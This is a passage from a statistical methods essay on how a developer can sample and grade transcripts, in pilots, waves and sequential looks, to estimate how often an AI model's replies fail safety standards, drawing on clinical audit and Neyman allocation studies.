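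This method estimates the failure rate for one fixed question, which is narrower than what the developer wants to know. That rate can change greatly with the wording. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. To estimate the rate in real traffic, the developer would need results for a representative sample of conversations, and in most of those the chance of failure is negligible. Angell and colleagues chose questions likely to provoke bad replies because they couldn't have checked their estimates otherwise.

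The experiments also covered only single questions and relied on an automatic judge. Extending the method to whole conversations would require a simulated user. The weights for successive replies would also be multiplied, which would probably make them less stable.

Importance sampling could still make a replay more precise. The developer could take a conversation where it suspects memory does harm and estimate the chance of a bad final reply with and without memory, using a few hundred weighted replies for each. This would show whether memory makes that reply riskier, but not how many extra failures result from longer conversations. Psychiatrists couldn't grade hundreds of replies per conversation, so the result would depend on the automatic judge.

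### Grading in waves

A developer can use a *multi-wave* design to estimate the failure rates that Neyman allocation requires. Graders first read a pilot sample. The developer uses the results to estimate how much outcomes vary within each stratum, then uses those estimates to decide how many transcripts to grade from each stratum in later waves.

McIsaac and Cook (2015), in *Adaptive sampling in two-phase designs*, simulated a study of 800 patients with psoriatic arthritis in which investigators could afford a particular blood test for only 200. They recommend testing patients in two waves of equal size. The first wave takes equal numbers from each combination of the outcome (whether the disease had progressed) and a cheap covariate (whether a routine test showed inflammation). The second uses the first wave's results to approximate the best overall allocation. They expect this design to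 improve efficiency by 5% to 20%, and their 95% intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time.

Recalculating the allocation after every patient generally gave the most precise estimates, but two waves were often nearly as precise and are much easier to run. How investigators used the pilot mattered more. When the blood test gave a numerical result, designs based on the pilot's raw variances were on the whole no more efficient than designs without a pilot, but designs based on a model fitted to the pilot data were clearly better. McIsaac and Cook also added two artificial observations to each stratum to steady the estimates.

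Han and colleagues adapted the approach to studies of when an event happens, and *Adaptive response-dependent two-phase designs* (2022) extends it to more than two stages.

Lotspeich and colleagues tested a two-wave design on records in which both the outcome and the exposure may be wrong. In simulations with 10,000 records and 400 audits, their design was up to 43% more efficient than a balanced sample, 74% more efficient than a case-control sample and 83% more efficient than a random one. In most settings, it was over 90% as efficient as an ideal design that used the true error rates. A third wave added almost nothing. The gains were smallest when the records were least accurate, because the phase-one data were then of little use for choosing which records to audit.

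In the same researchers' test on HIV records, splitting the 200 audits into two waves reduced the variance by a further 14%. The balanced sample had already reduced it by much more than that, compared with random sampling. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the phase-one records, which a developer can do without a pilot.

A pilot is most useful to the developer for showing how failures are spread across the classifier's scores. In the earlier example, reading 100 of the off arm's 500 highest-scoring flags would turn up about 12 failures, while reading 100 of the other 2,080 would turn up one. If both arms have a similar pattern, using it to decide how many flags to grade from each group would reduce the variance of the log risk ratio by about 30% compared with reading flags at random. A developer with grades from an earlier study could get most of this gain in a single wave.

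Shepherd, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Multiwave validation sampling for error-prone electronic health records*, sampled in waves for the audit of 996 children's records that Lumley and Chen describe. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Biometrics paper of the year* calls this the first known implementation of a multi-wave sampling design. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* reports that, to study childhood obesity, the investigators divided the records into 33 strata by the mother's weight gain, the child's recorded obesity and the length of follow-up. They then created new strata to study asthma. In each wave, they used what the previous chart reviews had found.

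The two outcomes needed very different amounts of checking. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports that the records were wrong about obesity in 0.6% of the reviewed charts and about asthma in 10.4%. Only 57% of the children whose records listed asthma had it. A developer tracking several kinds of failure could find similar differences among its classifiers and would have to read some transcripts to learn which flags to trust.

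A pilot can also improve the grading. In the chart reviews described in *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, investigators used a pilot wave to revise their instructions and check how well the auditors agreed. The next wave kept the same sampling plan but used the revised instructions. If a developer changes its definition of failure after the pilot, it should regrade the pilot transcripts under the new definition before combining them with later ones.

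### Why small pilots mislead

The pilots in these studies covered fairly common outcomes and exposures. When failures are rare, a pilot can make the allocation worse. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the off arm's absolute failure rate and starts with 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts. The best allocation gives 88% of gradings to the unflagged stratum. But 99.6% of such pilots will find no unflagged failures, and Neyman's formula will then give that stratum no further gradings. If a pilot does find one, the formula will give the unflagged stratum about 99% of gradings.

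*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) shows that in experiments with two arms, an allocation based on a pilot can at best halve the variance of an even split, but can increase it without limit. With bell-shaped outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, the even split is better unless the standard deviation in one arm is at least 1.43 times that in the other. With a pilot of 50, that ratio falls to 1.23. It is higher for outcomes with occasional extreme values, which rare failures resemble.

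The developer therefore has good reason not to use a pilot to divide gradings between its arms, since even the best split of its flagged gradings is barely better than an even one. For cases where the arms may differ more, Cai and Rafi tested ways of moving the pilot's allocation closer to an even split. In their simulations, this reduced the losses when the arms were similar and kept much of the gain when they weren't. If the pilot shows no variation in one arm, their basic rule uses an even split.

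*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a remedy for designs with several strata. If a stratum has size *N*, standard deviation *S* and *n* gradings so far, one more grading there reduces the variance by an amount proportional to *N*²*S*² ÷ [*n*(*n* + 1)]. The obvious method puts the pilot's estimate of *S* into this formula and grades wherever the result is largest. But if the pilot found no failures in a stratum, the estimate of *S* is zero and that stratum never gets another grading. TS-Neyman instead uses a value of *S* drawn at random from a plausible range. The range is wide for a stratum with few gradings, so that stratum continues to get some.

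Morikawa and colleagues tested this on five simulated strata in which a model's error rate ranged from 2% to 35%. The table shows mean squared error relative to an ideal allocation that uses the true standard deviations.

| Allocation method | Relative error (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers per stratum | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Pilot, then one allocation | 3.8 to 38 |
| Pilot, then the largest estimated gain each time | 4.7 to 79 |
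| TS-Neyman | 1.0 to 1.1 |

A larger budget doesn't make up for a bad pilot. When Morikawa and colleagues replayed real data on classifying online comments, the one-allocation method's error relative to the ideal allocation rose from 1.3 with 100 labels to nearly 16 with 2,000, because the ideal allocation kept improving while the one-allocation method kept neglecting the same strata. Equal allocation's relative error never exceeded 1.2 on the same data, so a team that distrusts its pilot loses little by ignoring it and dividing labels equally among the strata.

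TS-Neyman chooses one transcript at a time and assumes that each grade arrives before the next choice, but clinicians usually work in batches. The rarest errors in its simulations also affected one item in 50, whereas failures affect one in 25,000 unflagged transcripts in the off arm. If the team graded 200 unflagged transcripts and found no failures, the range of plausible failure rates would depend almost entirely on the team's starting assumption. Morikawa and colleagues themselves recommend minimum quotas for every stratum when evaluations guide deployment decisions.

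### Combining the pilot with later grades

Even with a sensible allocation, pooling the pilot grades with later ones can cause a large bias. Suppose a team grades 100 transcripts from a score band where 1% are failures, stops if it finds none, and otherwise grades 400 more. It will stop at 100 about 37% of the time. If it averages all its grades, its estimate of the failure rate will be about 0.7% on average.

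*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the pilot's weight in advance. For example, the team might decide that the pilot's average will always count for 20% of a band's estimate and the average of later gradings for 80%. Neither average is systematically too high or too low, so their combination isn't either. This works only if the team grades some new transcripts from every band, whatever the pilot found.

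Shen, Li and colleagues also pool information across strata. They were measuring how often language models solve exam problems on repeated attempts, and a problem that a model failed on every pilot attempt would appear to have no variance. Their method uses results from all the problems to give each one a variance estimate above zero. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, it reduced the variance by 13% to 34% on average compared with giving every problem the same number of attempts. An allocation based on the true success rates, about which a short pilot gives only limited information, would have reduced it by about 60%.

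Liu and colleagues found that intervals can be too narrow after a pilot, even when the estimate is unbiased. A developer with only 2,000 gradings may therefore do better to set its sampling rates in advance, from old grades or a reasonable guess, and use the pilot mainly to test its instructions and predict how many gradings it will need.

If the developer does let the pilot guide later waves, it should write down the allocation rule and the minimum quotas before grading begins. Lotspeich and colleagues required at least ten records per stratum, but in a band where 1% of transcripts are failures, ten gradings would find none 90% of the time. A better minimum is half the gradings the band would receive if graders chose flags at random. With 1,000 gradings, that is about 400 for the 2,080 lower-scoring flags in the off arm. Under this minimum, no failure can count for more than twice what it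 would in a random sample of flags.

The rule should also use failure rates pooled across the arms and give each score band the same sampling rate in both arms. Otherwise a chance difference between the arms in the pilot would change how carefully the team examines each arm later.

### When to stop

Grading in waves lets the team check the result after each wave, but stopping as soon as it is significant raises the chance of a false alarm. If the feature has no effect and the team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal waves, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant effect at least once. Adding another wave because a result was nearly significant also raises the chance of a false alarm.

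The simplest protection is to stop grading at a fixed total of confirmed failures across both arms, without checking how many came from each. For a ratio of 2, the developer needs 25 + 49, or 74. Suppose graders read the same fraction of each arm's flags, in random order. If the feature has no effect, each confirmed failure is equally likely to come from either arm, however long it takes to reach 74. The developer can conclude that the feature increases failures if at least 46 of the 74 come from the on arm. If the true ratio is 2, the chance of this is about 83%. The calculation treats failures as independent, so the target should be higher if some users have several.

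This rule also lets the developer plan without knowing in advance how many flags are real failures. A pilot of 200 flagged transcripts per arm would find about 18 failures in total, suggesting that it will take about 1,600 gradings to reach 74. The pilot could easily find 14 or 23 instead, which would suggest about 2,100 or 1,300. The person who updates the budget needs only the total number of failures, so the team can keep the arm labels hidden until grading ends. The plan should also set a maximum number of gradings, in case failures are much rarer than expected.

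Developers sometimes have good reason to look at the results early, because users may be coming to harm while graders work. Clinical trials handle this with *group sequential* designs, which allow a few planned looks and require stronger evidence at the early ones. McIsaac and Cook prefer two waves to constant updating, and they compare this to preferring group sequential designs over continuous monitoring. With two equally spaced looks, a standard rule is to stop halfway only if the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect) is below 0.005, and otherwise to require a p-value below 0.048 at the end. These thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

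In the running example, the team would take its halfway look after grading 500 flagged transcripts per arm. It would stop there only if the estimated ratio were about 2.4 or higher, which has roughly a 28% chance if the true ratio is 2. A study that stops early will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. That may be acceptable for a decision to switch the feature off, but the team should report that it stopped early, and it could finish the planned gradings afterwards to get a better estimate.

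All the waves should come from the same phase-one table. If later waves include newer conversations, a change in traffic or in the model could look like a change in failure rates. In that case, the developer should treat each period as a separate stratum and sample both arms from it. Graders' standards may also change over several weeks. To check for this, the developer can mix some first-wave transcripts into later waves, without telling the graders, and compare the new grades with the original ones.
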